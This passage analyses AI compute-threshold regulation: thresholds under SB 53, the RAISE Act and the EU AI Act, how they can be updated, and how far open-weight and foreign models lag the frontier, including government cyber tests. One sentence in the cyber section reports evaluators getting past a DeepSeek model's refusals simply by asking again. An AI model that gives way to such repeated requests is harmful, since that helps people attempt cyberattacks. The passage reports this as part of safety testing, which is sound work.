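The statement covers only "most" of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and it names none of them. Those releases include smaller models such as Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as Anthropic's strongest line, Mythos and Fable, so the largest models may be the exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public information, replied to backslashN that Fable, Mythos and probably Opus 5.5 could all be above 10^26. Nesov guesses that the frontier models below that level were earlier versions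 of Opus.

The statement does not cover unreleased models. Anthropic's charts show three of them, from August, September and November. The November model is the most capable that Anthropic uses internally, and scores 186.3 on the company's index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. Kaplan's figure does not cover the November model's compute, or the models of OpenAI, Google or any other company.

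Even on this narrow reading, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP no longer separates frontier models from the rest. Anthropic still has general duties under SB 53 if it has trained, or begun to train, any model above the threshold, but the duties for individual models don't apply to those below it. Of the thresholds now in force, only Europe's is low enough to cover a frontier model of 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

Kaplan also predicted that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP for any training run, even if it didn't limit the pace of its research. Such a company would have no obligations under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, whatever its revenue and however dangerous its models. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, and 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in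 AI research. But the laws either don't count the compute used in failed experiments or don't mention it.

### Hooker's critique and the filter reply

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are likely to fail. Better data, fine-tuning, step-by-step reasoning and access to tools can all improve a model with little or no additional training compute. No one can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale, so legislators have no scientific basis for choosing 10^25, 10^26 or any other number.

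Hooker gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which outperformed Falcon, an older model with 180 billion. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND formula, that comes to about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama 3 had about 1/22 of Falcon's parameters and used about a fifth of the compute. Compute is the better measure of the two, but ranking the models by compute would still put Falcon first.

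Defenders of thresholds can accept nearly all of this. A small new model can beat a large old one without undermining the kind of first filter that Heim and Koessler proposed, because new dangers should appear first in the leading models of the day, whose developers have the most compute and the best methods. If the threshold catches those models, the regulator learns of a dangerous ability when it first appears and has time to prepare before cheaper models acquire it. On this view, Hooker's example doesn't count against thresholds, because neither Llama 3 8B nor Falcon was at the frontier and a filter didn't need to catch either.

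The logic is sound, but it relies on the leading models being above the line, and that was a forecast.

The forecast seemed reliable in 2024, when Scharre reported that the compute used for the largest models was doubling about every seven months. From roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023, that trend reaches about 10^27 by mid-2026, which matches Sacks's figure for leading models, as reported by EconoTimes. But at least some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier this year used less than a tenth of that amount.

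The reply therefore fails, at least in part, for a threshold of 10^26. It still holds for 10^25, since nothing Anthropic has published suggests that a frontier model used less compute than that. Efficiency gains alone won't necessarily bring a frontier model below 10^25 either, because the drift formula applies to a fixed capability, and leading developers have usually used their gains to build stronger models rather than to reach the same capability with less compute. But they could choose otherwise, and a law with a threshold of 10^26 gives them a reason to keep training compute just below it.

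Covering the leading models also helps only if somebody acts on the warning they provide. Nesov supposes that Fable 5 needed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods introduced since then cut the compute required by a factor of three. On those assumptions, an equally capable model would now need about 10^26 FLOP, and another year of progress at the two rates in the table would reduce that to 3.7 × 10^25 or 1.7 × 10^25. A regulator that examined Fable 5 would know what such a model could do, but under California's law it would not be told about later models that matched it.

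Heim and Koessler said that regulators should update their thresholds and combine them with other measures, so the events of 2026 are a stronger objection to laws that leave the number unchanged than to their proposal. Kaplan's figures suggest that a threshold meant to catch the frontier may now have to come down. Raising the number over time and letting older models drop out had seemed natural while the largest training runs kept growing.

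## Who can change a threshold, and by what rule

If a threshold goes out of date as quickly as the figures for algorithmic efficiency suggest, someone has to be able to change it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that any law with a compute threshold include a way to update it. Most such laws do, but as of December 2026 nobody had used one of these provisions to change a threshold's value.

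### Reasons to lower it and reasons to raise it

Heim and Koessler expect that regulators will have to update compute thresholds, and they give reasons for moving them in either direction.

The main reason to lower a threshold is that better methods let developers train equally capable models with less compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, made this point about California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It noted that the threshold already left out DeepSeek's latest models, which US government testers had found much easier to hijack than comparable American models.

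Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency gains as the fastest that a threshold might need to fall. The right rate could be slower, because a model of a given ability may become less dangerous over time. AI may turn out to help defenders more than attackers, for example, or society may get better at coping with attacks. (Some security proposals would make such factors decide the threshold.)

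One reason to raise a threshold is evidence that the models it covers are safe. Regulators chose today's thresholds as a precaution, when they knew little about what these models could do. If tests keep finding nothing dangerous in models just above the threshold, examining them wastes effort. But such evidence goes out of date. If tests found nothing dangerous in models trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, that is weak evidence about models trained with the same compute in 2027, because the later ones will be more capable.

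The other reasons to raise the threshold concern workload, which grows for both small developers and regulators as chips get cheaper. Heim and Koessler point out that raising it for this reason means accepting more risk. Lowering it to follow efficiency gains would instead bring start-ups and university groups under the rules. It would be better to deal with the workload through lighter duties or a larger staff, and to set the threshold according to the evidence on danger.

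### Delegated acts in the European Union

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act lets the Commission change details of a law without the need for a new law.

The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block the act by objecting within three months, and can extend that period by another three. They can also revoke the Commission's power. Once an act is in force, a member state or a company directly affected by the act can ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul it.

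Six months is quick for a change in the law. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by about 40% at the lower efficiency rate used earlier (2.7-fold a year) and by about 60% at the higher one (sixfold a year).

The Commission has been slower to decide than the procedure requires. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it would brief member states on its plans in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, based on an internal note. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory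 threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update. The European Commission's consolidated text still sets the threshold at 10^25.

Article 51(3) gives the Commission little guidance. It mentions "algorithmic improvements", which are a reason to lower the threshold, and "increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler suspect that the second reflects a misunderstanding, because cheaper hardware affects only how many developers reach the threshold. The article leaves out both better knowledge of which models are dangerous and changes in how well society can cope.

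The Act's text does give France and Germany an argument. Heim and Koessler interpret its standard of "the most advanced" models as one that changes over time, so the threshold should rise as frontier models use more compute. In 2025 that reading seemed to favour a higher threshold. The case for raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP has been weak since Kaplan disclosed that some frontier Claude models used less compute than that.

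### California's yearly review

In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, it must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to the section of SB 53 reproduced in the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour a fixed compute threshold over a measure of capability. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that suits the state law's purposes. If Congress adopted 10^25 FLOP without overriding California's law, the department would have a reason to recommend the same number.

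Earlier California proposals would have given state officials more power. Under SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, a state agency would have set the compute threshold by regulation from 2027. The original definition would have stayed in force until the agency acted, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. LegiPlex, a legislation tracker, summarises the bill as requiring new regulations every year. An early draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to the California State Assembly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the final version removed this power, so the legislature must now adopt any change.

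This route is slow. The first report will arrive at the start of 2027, and an ordinary California bill passed that year takes effect in January 2028, unless a two-thirds majority makes it effective at once. By January 2028, SB 53 will have been in force for two years, long enough for the compute needed for a given capability to fall by a factor of 7 to 36. The governor can also veto the bill, and companies can lobby against it at every stage.

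No recommendation has yet led to a change. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives January 1, 2027 as the due date for the first report. The department stopped taking public comments on June 1, 2026, six months before Kaplan's statement about the Claude models. The law requires it to assess recent evidence, so it can and should still consider that statement.

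### Rules written by a federal agency

A US agency can change a threshold much as the European Commission can, if Congress or the president has given it the power. Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them "as needed on a regular basis". Heim and Koessler thought the secretary should check at least every couple of months whether the threshold needed changing.

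An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, answers them and publishes a final rule. This process often takes a year or more. Affected companies can then sue, for example by arguing that the agency gave no good reason for its threshold. Commerce took about ten months to propose its reporting rule and had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order. No agency has since had the power to update a federal reporting threshold.

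A power that Congress grants by statute is harder to remove. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote a model bill that would have given a federal administrator full power to change the bill's technical thresholds, including the definitions of a "high-compute AI developer" and a "major AI hardware cluster". The stated purpose was to ensure the definitions still protected against major security risks as algorithms became more efficient. Critics had faulted the bill for using fixed thresholds, and its supporters pointed to this clause in response. Congress did not adopt the bill. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, would similarly let a state commission adjust a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

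An administrator with the power to change a threshold can loosen regulation as well as tighten it. Raising the threshold to 10^28 FLOP, for example, would leave nobody covered. A legislature can limit that risk by requiring the agency to publish its reasons, or by letting it lower the threshold on its own but not raise it.

South Korea's government set its threshold by decree, so it can change the number without a vote in the National Assembly. It has kept the original 10^26 FLOP.

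### A new statute

A legislature can always change both the threshold and the duties attached to it by passing another law. How long this takes varies widely. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* on July 8, 2026, less than eight months after the Commission proposed it, but did not change the compute threshold. New York's March 2026 amendments dropped the cost requirement from the test for frontier models but kept the figure of 10^26. Opponents of a statute can try to defeat it in the legislature or persuade the executive to veto it, but to challenge it in court they usually need a constitutional argument.

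California may soon use this route again. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 2026) announced recommendations for safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing, and a state power to order the emergency shutdown of a model. If the legislature adopts baseline standards for every company, the level of the compute threshold will matter less.

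A federal statute could also prevent California from changing its threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a frontier developer's proposal to write the state laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, into federal law and then override the states. If Congress copied the 10^26 figure but not the yearly review, only Congress could correct it.

### A threshold that falls with efficiency

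Legislators could instead write a formula into the law, so that the number changes without a new decision. The simplest one divides the threshold each year by the estimated gain in efficiency:

T(t) = T₀ / g^t

T₀ is the starting threshold. As in the drift formula, g is the yearly gain and t is the number of years. With g = 2.7, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP falls to 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, so it still covers roughly the same level of capability.

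This version treats all developers alike, although some have better methods than others. A proposal published while Executive Order 14110 was in force would have adjusted the reporting threshold for each company's methods. A company using standard methods would report above 10^26 FLOP. A company with better methods would report once its model reached the capability that standard methods achieve with 10^26. In symbols, a company reports if

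C × e > 10^26

where C is its training compute and e is how many times less compute its methods need than the standard ones. Suppose that two companies each train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The company with standard methods has e = 1 and doesn't report. If the other company's methods are four times as efficient, its product is 1.2 × 10^26, so it does.

The proposal acknowledged that regulators would struggle to agree on a baseline and would have to revise it as better methods became standard. A reply raised the more basic objection that complex rules are harder to enforce. It argued that a threshold that only decides who must report should be simple, and that covering the most powerful models of the day matters more than continuing to cover a fixed level of capability.

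The objection is convincing against a separate e for every company. The regulator would have to test each company's training methods, which are among its most closely guarded secrets, before knowing whether the company had to report. The objection is much weaker against a single official value of g, which requires only one extra division a year.

### A threshold tied to the largest run

Another formula makes the threshold a multiple of the largest known training run:

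T(t) = f × L(t)

The threshold is f × L(t), where L(t) is the compute of the largest run so far and f is a fixed number. With f = 0.1 and a largest run of 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning forecast a stable count of 14 to 16 new models a year under this rule. They suggest fixing L at the start of each three-month period, so that a rival's record-breaking run mid-period doesn't change anyone's duties until the next period.

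To compare the two formulas, suppose both start at the executive order's 10^26 FLOP in 2023. The largest run that year was Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25, so f has to be 2. For 2026, the table uses David Sacks's figure of 10^27 FLOP for leading models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast of two models above 10^27 by the end of that year is consistent with his figure.

| Year | Largest known run (FLOP) | Threshold at twice the largest run | Threshold divided by 2.7 a year | Threshold divided by 6 a year |
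|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2024 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2025 | Above 10^26 | Above 2 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 2026 | About 10^27 | About 2 × 10^27 | 5.1 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The threshold tied to the largest training run rises, while the one adjusted for efficiency gains falls. By 2026 the first is about 390 times as high as the second at the slower efficiency rate, and more than 4,000 times as high at the faster rate.

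They would also give a regulator very different workloads. At 2 × 10^27 FLOP the law would cover a model or two at most. At 5.1 × 10^24 it would cover more than the 77 models that Kumar and Manning forecast above 10^25 by the end of 2026. (That figure is their own yearly median; steady growth from April 2025 would give about 60.) At 4.6 × 10^23 it would cover even Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024.

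The threshold still rises with a smaller f. At one-tenth of the largest run, it would have risen from 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023 to 10^26 in 2026, and would now miss the frontier Claude models trained with less compute than that.

The efficiency formula ties the threshold to a level of capability that was worrying in 2023, even if society has since adapted to it. The formula based on the largest run picks out the developers that spend the most on training. That was a reasonable way to find the most capable models when they were also the models with the most compute, but that link has weakened. For a law meant to catch dangerous models, the efficiency formula at least moves the threshold in the right direction.

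### A threshold that expires

A legislature can also give the threshold an end date, so that someone has to look at it again. The efficiency rate gives a sensible lifetime. If the legislature will accept the compute needed for a capability falling by a factor of m before the next decision, the threshold should last

n = ln m / ln g

years. For m = 3, that is about 13 months at the slower rate and 7 months at the faster one. A threshold that took effect in January 2026 would have expired in February 2027 or August 2026.

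The rule that takes effect on the end date matters more than the date. If the law stops applying, developers who dislike it only have to delay its renewal. If the threshold drops to a stricter number, such as a tenth of the old one, those developers have a reason to help the regulator choose a new threshold in time. If the old number continues, as in SB 1047's fallback, nobody is under pressure to act. The stricter default seems best for a reporting duty, where covering too many models for a few months does little harm. It would be rash for a licence, because a deadlock in the legislature could stop dozens of harmless releases.

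None of the compute thresholds in force has an end date. In the EU, the Commission's power to amend the threshold lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

### Predictability and manipulation

Developers want to know which rules will apply before they commit tens of millions of dollars to a training run. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) warn that regulators who act too early can entrench bad policies, while waiting leaves society exposed. A fixed number is the most predictable choice, but it makes only coverage predictable. A developer can be certain that its model falls below 10^26 FLOP even if the model is dangerous and nobody in government knows it.

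A formula can also be predictable, depending on where its inputs come from. If the law fixes g at 2.7, a developer can calculate the threshold for any future year, but the figure may be badly wrong. Having an agency re-estimate g each year makes the threshold more accurate but harder to plan for. Uncertainty about g also compounds over time. Ho and colleagues' full range for the yearly gain runs from 1 to 50, so after three years a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could be anywhere from 10^26 down to 8 × 10^20.

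Developers would also supply much of the data. Estimating g requires knowing how much compute went into recent models, which companies rarely publish. Kaplan says outside estimates for Claude have been too high. If estimates for new models are too high and those for old models are about right, efficiency appears to grow more slowly than it does, and the threshold stays too high. A company that wants to avoid regulation can therefore benefit from not publishing its compute figures.

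Adjusting for each company's methods would give developers even more influence. A company would probably measure e by training small models with its own methods and with the standard ones. But many innovations help more in large runs, as the switch to the Transformer did, so a company could make its methods look ordinary by testing them on small enough models. In the earlier example, a measured e of 2 instead of 4 would reduce the product from 1.2 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^25, and the company would not have to report.

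If a threshold is tied to the largest training run, one company can change which models are covered. Suppose the threshold is one-tenth of the largest run. If a developer trains a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold rises to 10^27, and rivals' models trained with 5 × 10^26 are no longer covered, even though those models haven't changed. Ordinary competition can have this effect, though few companies would spend that much just to loosen a rule. A developer can also keep its largest run secret, which holds the threshold down and leaves smaller rivals covered.

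The Institute for Law & AI's *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025), written for the working group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, offer a more practical compromise. They acknowledge that updates can create uncertainty and that agencies may lack the knowledge to update thresholds well. They recommend reviews at predictable intervals, set procedures, consistent timelines and a competent agency with enough resources. The report's draft, as quoted in BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*, called for thresholds to be "flexible and readily updated".

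A formula would still be useful in such a review as a starting point. The agency would have to adopt its result or explain why not. Changes should apply only to training runs that begin after the announcement, so that the rules don't change partway through a run. The agency could also set the threshold low enough to leave room for future improvements in post-training. Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about a factor of ten. If all methods improve at the rates above, that buffer would last 15 to 28 months, which is long enough for a yearly review.

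The EU is closest to this arrangement, since the Commission can change the threshold within months and the Parliament and the Council can block the change. But the Act doesn't say when the Commission has to decide. A fixed date each year would force it to choose between raising the threshold, as some governments want, and following the evidence for keeping or lowering it.

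## How far adversaries lag behind the frontier

A law can make a developer test its model, delay the release or guard the weights against theft, but it can't stop a laboratory in another country from training an equally capable model. Domestic oversight therefore keeps a capability from an adversary only until the adversary can get it some other way. The adversary lag is the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when a particular adversary has it.

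Suppose a US law holds back a model for nine months, and a Chinese laboratory matches it after four. For the last five months, the law no longer keeps the capability from China, though it may still prevent accidents and misuse at home. Likewise, if a compute threshold covers a model weaker than one anyone can download, the extra oversight may be useful for other reasons, but it doesn't keep the capability from adversaries.

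The lag also depends on who the adversary is. A government can turn to its country's own AI companies, while a criminal gang mostly has to use models that others have built. Open-weight models put an upper limit on the lag for both, because anyone with enough chips can download and run them. Outsiders can also test these models, so most measurements of the lag compare them with the best closed models. Customers can use closed models only through the developer's service.

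### A forecast of two to three years

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In 2024, Scharre projected how developers cut off in this way would fare if the controls worked perfectly. They would get no chips better than Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and would have to compensate by buying more of them and running them for longer. The projection otherwise favored the developers, because it ignored the engineering problems of training on so many old chips and assumed the developers could use every new training method as soon as anyone else could.

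Under these assumptions, a frontier model that cost about $280 million to train in 2024 would cost a restricted developer about $1 billion, nearly four times as much. The difference would grow to about five times in 2025 and ten times by 2027, as other developers moved to newer chips.

A developer that can't pay the penalty can wait for better methods to reduce the compute it needs. Scharre assumed that efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, so two doublings, or about 17 months, cancel a fourfold penalty. A tenfold penalty takes about 28 months, which fits Scharre's conclusion that restricted developers could match frontier models only after two to three years.

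Chinese developers have done much better than that. For each record-setting open-weight model, *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures how much earlier a proprietary model had reached the same score on a general capability index. The gap was widest, at 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and has since shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months.

The forecast's main condition didn't hold, though. Scharre listed the gaps in the controls at the time: smugglers were reportedly bringing banned chips into China, Chinese researchers could rent computing from cloud providers, and Nvidia had sold Chinese firms about 100,000 chips designed to comply with the original rules before the US banned those too. The comparison shows that a legislator shouldn't count on a lag of two or three years under the controls that governments have managed to enforce. Because of those gaps, it doesn't show how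 far a fully isolated developer would fall behind.

### What current measurements find

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the most recent measurement, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models released at different times. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up the first date on which a publicly available proprietary model matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

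The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. It grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so measuring it on release day understates how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier on average.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag on its capabilities index over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, which gives four months. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It used a lenient test, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

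Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a similar lag, about 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks that AI models can complete. That length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but such short trends are a poor basis for a forecast.

These figures may be too low, because open-weight models do worse on tests their developers haven't seen. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers work harder to raise their scores on public benchmarks. Private benchmarks are closer to what an attacker needs, which is a model that can solve problems without published answers.

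### The gap in cyberattack skills

The lag in the skill that worries a government can be longer or shorter than a general index shows. For cyberattacks, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch AI's index built from cybersecurity tests. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a score of 160. That put it between GPT-5.4, released in March with 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April with 162. The best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

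The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, directly. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks. In one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

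AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed by its tests. Other evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's general measure of the lag grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Its cyber figure for October 2026 is at the upper end of AISI's range. The lag is clearly months, not years, but it is hard to tell whether it is still shrinking.

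A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. On Raschka's general measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind the frontier when its weights came out. In July 2026, British and American government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which used ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

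Part of the reason is that the frontier moves in jumps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Open-weight models lagged this jump by roughly six months. They hadn't matched it by July, but by October GLM-5.3 was within two points of GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's cyber index. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 also built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, working out the flaws from patches that hadn't yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

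An adversary that waits may also pay less. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far. Safeguards did little to hinder the testers, who got past the DeepSeek model's occasional refusals by asking again.

### Models that nobody has released

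All these measurements count from a closed model's public release. The company has usually had the model for some time by then, so the lag behind its best internal model is longer. If, hypothetically, Anthropic had used a model as capable as Fable 5.1 internally for three months before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about six months behind the true frontier rather than three. Both Raschka and Epoch AI acknowledge this effect, and Anthropic's unreleased November model is one example.

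The same correction applies to the adversary. Moonshot had Kimi K3 before it published the weights, and government testers had already reported on the model while AISI was still waiting for the weights. Alibaba offers another Chinese model, Qwen3-Max, only through its own service. A Chinese government agency could in principle use either company's models before anyone can download them.

The published gap understates how far a criminal gang that depends on downloaded models lags behind the frontier, because it leaves out the time the frontier model spent inside the company before release. For a foreign government, the published gap could be too short or too long, because the relevant gap is between the two countries' best internal models, which no outsider can measure.

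### Estimating the lag from compute

A regulator who can't observe the lag can try to calculate it. Suppose the frontier model used F operations, and the adversary's largest training run on the same date used A. The adversary's largest run grows by a factor of h each year, and better methods make each operation worth g times as much. After t years the adversary's run is equivalent to A × hᵗ × gᵗ of today's operations. Setting this equal to F and solving for t gives

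lag = ln(F / A) / (ln g + ln h)

With a tenfold compute gap, g = 3 and h = 2, the lag is 2.30 / (1.10 + 0.69) ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months. With g = 6, Ho and colleagues' estimate of the efficiency gain, the lag is about 11 months. The table also shows the lag for an adversary whose runs can't grow (h = 1), as might happen under strict chip controls.

| Compute gap (F / A) | Yearly growth in the adversary's largest run (h) | Lag if g = 3 | Lag if g = 6 |
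|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 25 months | 15 months |
| 10 | 2 | 15 months | 11 months |
| 100 | 1 | 50 months | 31 months |
| 100 | 2 | 31 months | 22 months |

The lag grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, so a lead ten times larger only doubles the lag. A country that spends more on compute to stay further ahead therefore gains little extra time.

None of the inputs is easy to find. The distribution of the world's AI chips is a rough guide to F / A. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven. But no company uses a whole country's chips in one training run, so the ratio between the largest runs could be quite different. For h, Epoch AI's estimates show that compute growth varies widely between companies. The compute for Moonshot's main model rose from 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP in July 2025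 to 5.8 × 10^24 in January 2026, a rate of more than threefold a year. DeepSeek's grew by only about a quarter between December 2024 and December 2025.

Two models from the same data provide a check on the formula. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute and nearly the same score (148 against 150). Better methods alone would have taken 27 months to make up that elevenfold difference at g = 3, or 16 months at g = 6. To make it up in under six months, methods would have had to improve about 170-fold a year, far above the 50-fold upper end of Ho and colleagues' range.

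Other factors must explain most of the difference. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and the true number may be lower, as Kaplan says it was for Claude. OpenAI may have used its compute inefficiently. Kimi's score may also partly reflect tuning for public benchmarks, or shortcuts that the formula leaves out. The formula is more useful for seeing which inputs matter than for predicting a date, and its answer is better treated as a high estimate.

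The estimated lag can also be too short if companies keep their methods secret. Scharre assumed that restricted developers would have free access to new methods, but noted that some leading laboratories had begun to withhold information. If an adversary could learn or invent only enough to improve twofold a year, the lag for a tenfold gap would rise from 15 months to about 20.

### Theft, distillation and smuggled chips

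Stealing a model's weights bypasses the formula, because the thief doesn't have to train anything. If spies copy a model one month after its training ends, the lag is one month, whether the victim's compute advantage was tenfold or a thousandfold. Only security at the developer helps prevent this; better chip controls, a larger domestic lead and a delayed release do not.

The thief does need chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it. Training the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, which requires 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would take almost three years on 1,000 H100-class chips at 40% utilisation. The same chips, running at a tenth of their peak speed, could generate about 125,000 tokens a second, enough to run more than a thousand copies of the model at 100 tokens a second each.

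Distillation shortens the lag without removing it. If it reduces the compute that the adversary needs by a factor of d, the formula becomes

lag = ln(F / (A × d)) / (ln g + ln h)

With the same tenfold gap, g = 3 and h = 2, a threefold saving cuts the lag from 15 months to 8. Pistillo and Villalobos's upper estimate was a tenfold saving, which would cancel the gap. In practice some lag would remain, because the adversary has to collect the stronger model's outputs and train on them. It can begin only when the developer gives outsiders access to that model, so holding the model back protects against distillation but not, in the same way, against theft.

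Distillation may also transfer some skills better than others, which The Decoder suggests could explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than the leading US models on software exploits. This is plausible because closed developers try to stop their models from helping with attacks, so an adversary can collect plenty of good examples of ordinary programming but far fewer of working exploits. If so, safeguards on a closed model slow foreign copying as well as misuse by customers. But a low score on one test is weak evidence of how Moonshot trained its model.

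The formula still holds when chips are smuggled, but its inputs are wrong. If smuggling lets an adversary double its largest run, an apparent tenfold gap is really fivefold, and the lag falls from 15 months to 11. Rented chips have the same effect, because a count by country doesn't attribute compute to China when a Chinese company trains in a data centre abroad. An official who relies on legal chip sales will therefore tend to overestimate the lag, and by the most when the controls are least effective.

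### The AI Diffusion Rule

One US regulation tied a compute threshold to what adversaries could already get. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule is best known for sorting countries into tiers for chip exports, but it also introduced the first US export controls on model weights. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more, with an exception for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries.

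Two exemptions linked the control to foreign availability. Published weights were exempt, since they can't be withdrawn once anyone can download them. A closed model was also exempt if it was less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if its training took more than 10^26 operations. The threshold would therefore rise automatically as open-weight models improved.

The logic is sound for export controls, which are meant to deny a capability to others. Once an equally good model is free to download, requiring a licence to export a closed one burdens its developer without denying anyone the capability. The logic applies less well to domestic safety duties. A dangerous model is still dangerous when another is available, and its developer can still watch for misuse.

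How well such an exemption works depends on how the regulator decides which model is more powerful. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's closed model Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a figure it also labels speculative. Kimi K2.5 used about one eighty-sixth as much compute and scored slightly higher, 148.2 against 147.4. If officials compared capability, Grok 4's weights would have stopped needing a licence in January 2026, when Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, whereas the requirement would have remained if they compared compute. Only a comparison of capability tracks foreign availability, but it gives up some of the simplicity that makes a compute threshold attractive.

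The exemption also could only raise the threshold, but to follow the adversary's position properly, the threshold would have had to fall as well. A closed model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP needed no licence, however far ahead of every open-weight model it was. An American company could also have raised the threshold for its competitors by publishing a strong enough open-weight model, because the exemption did not depend on foreign developers.

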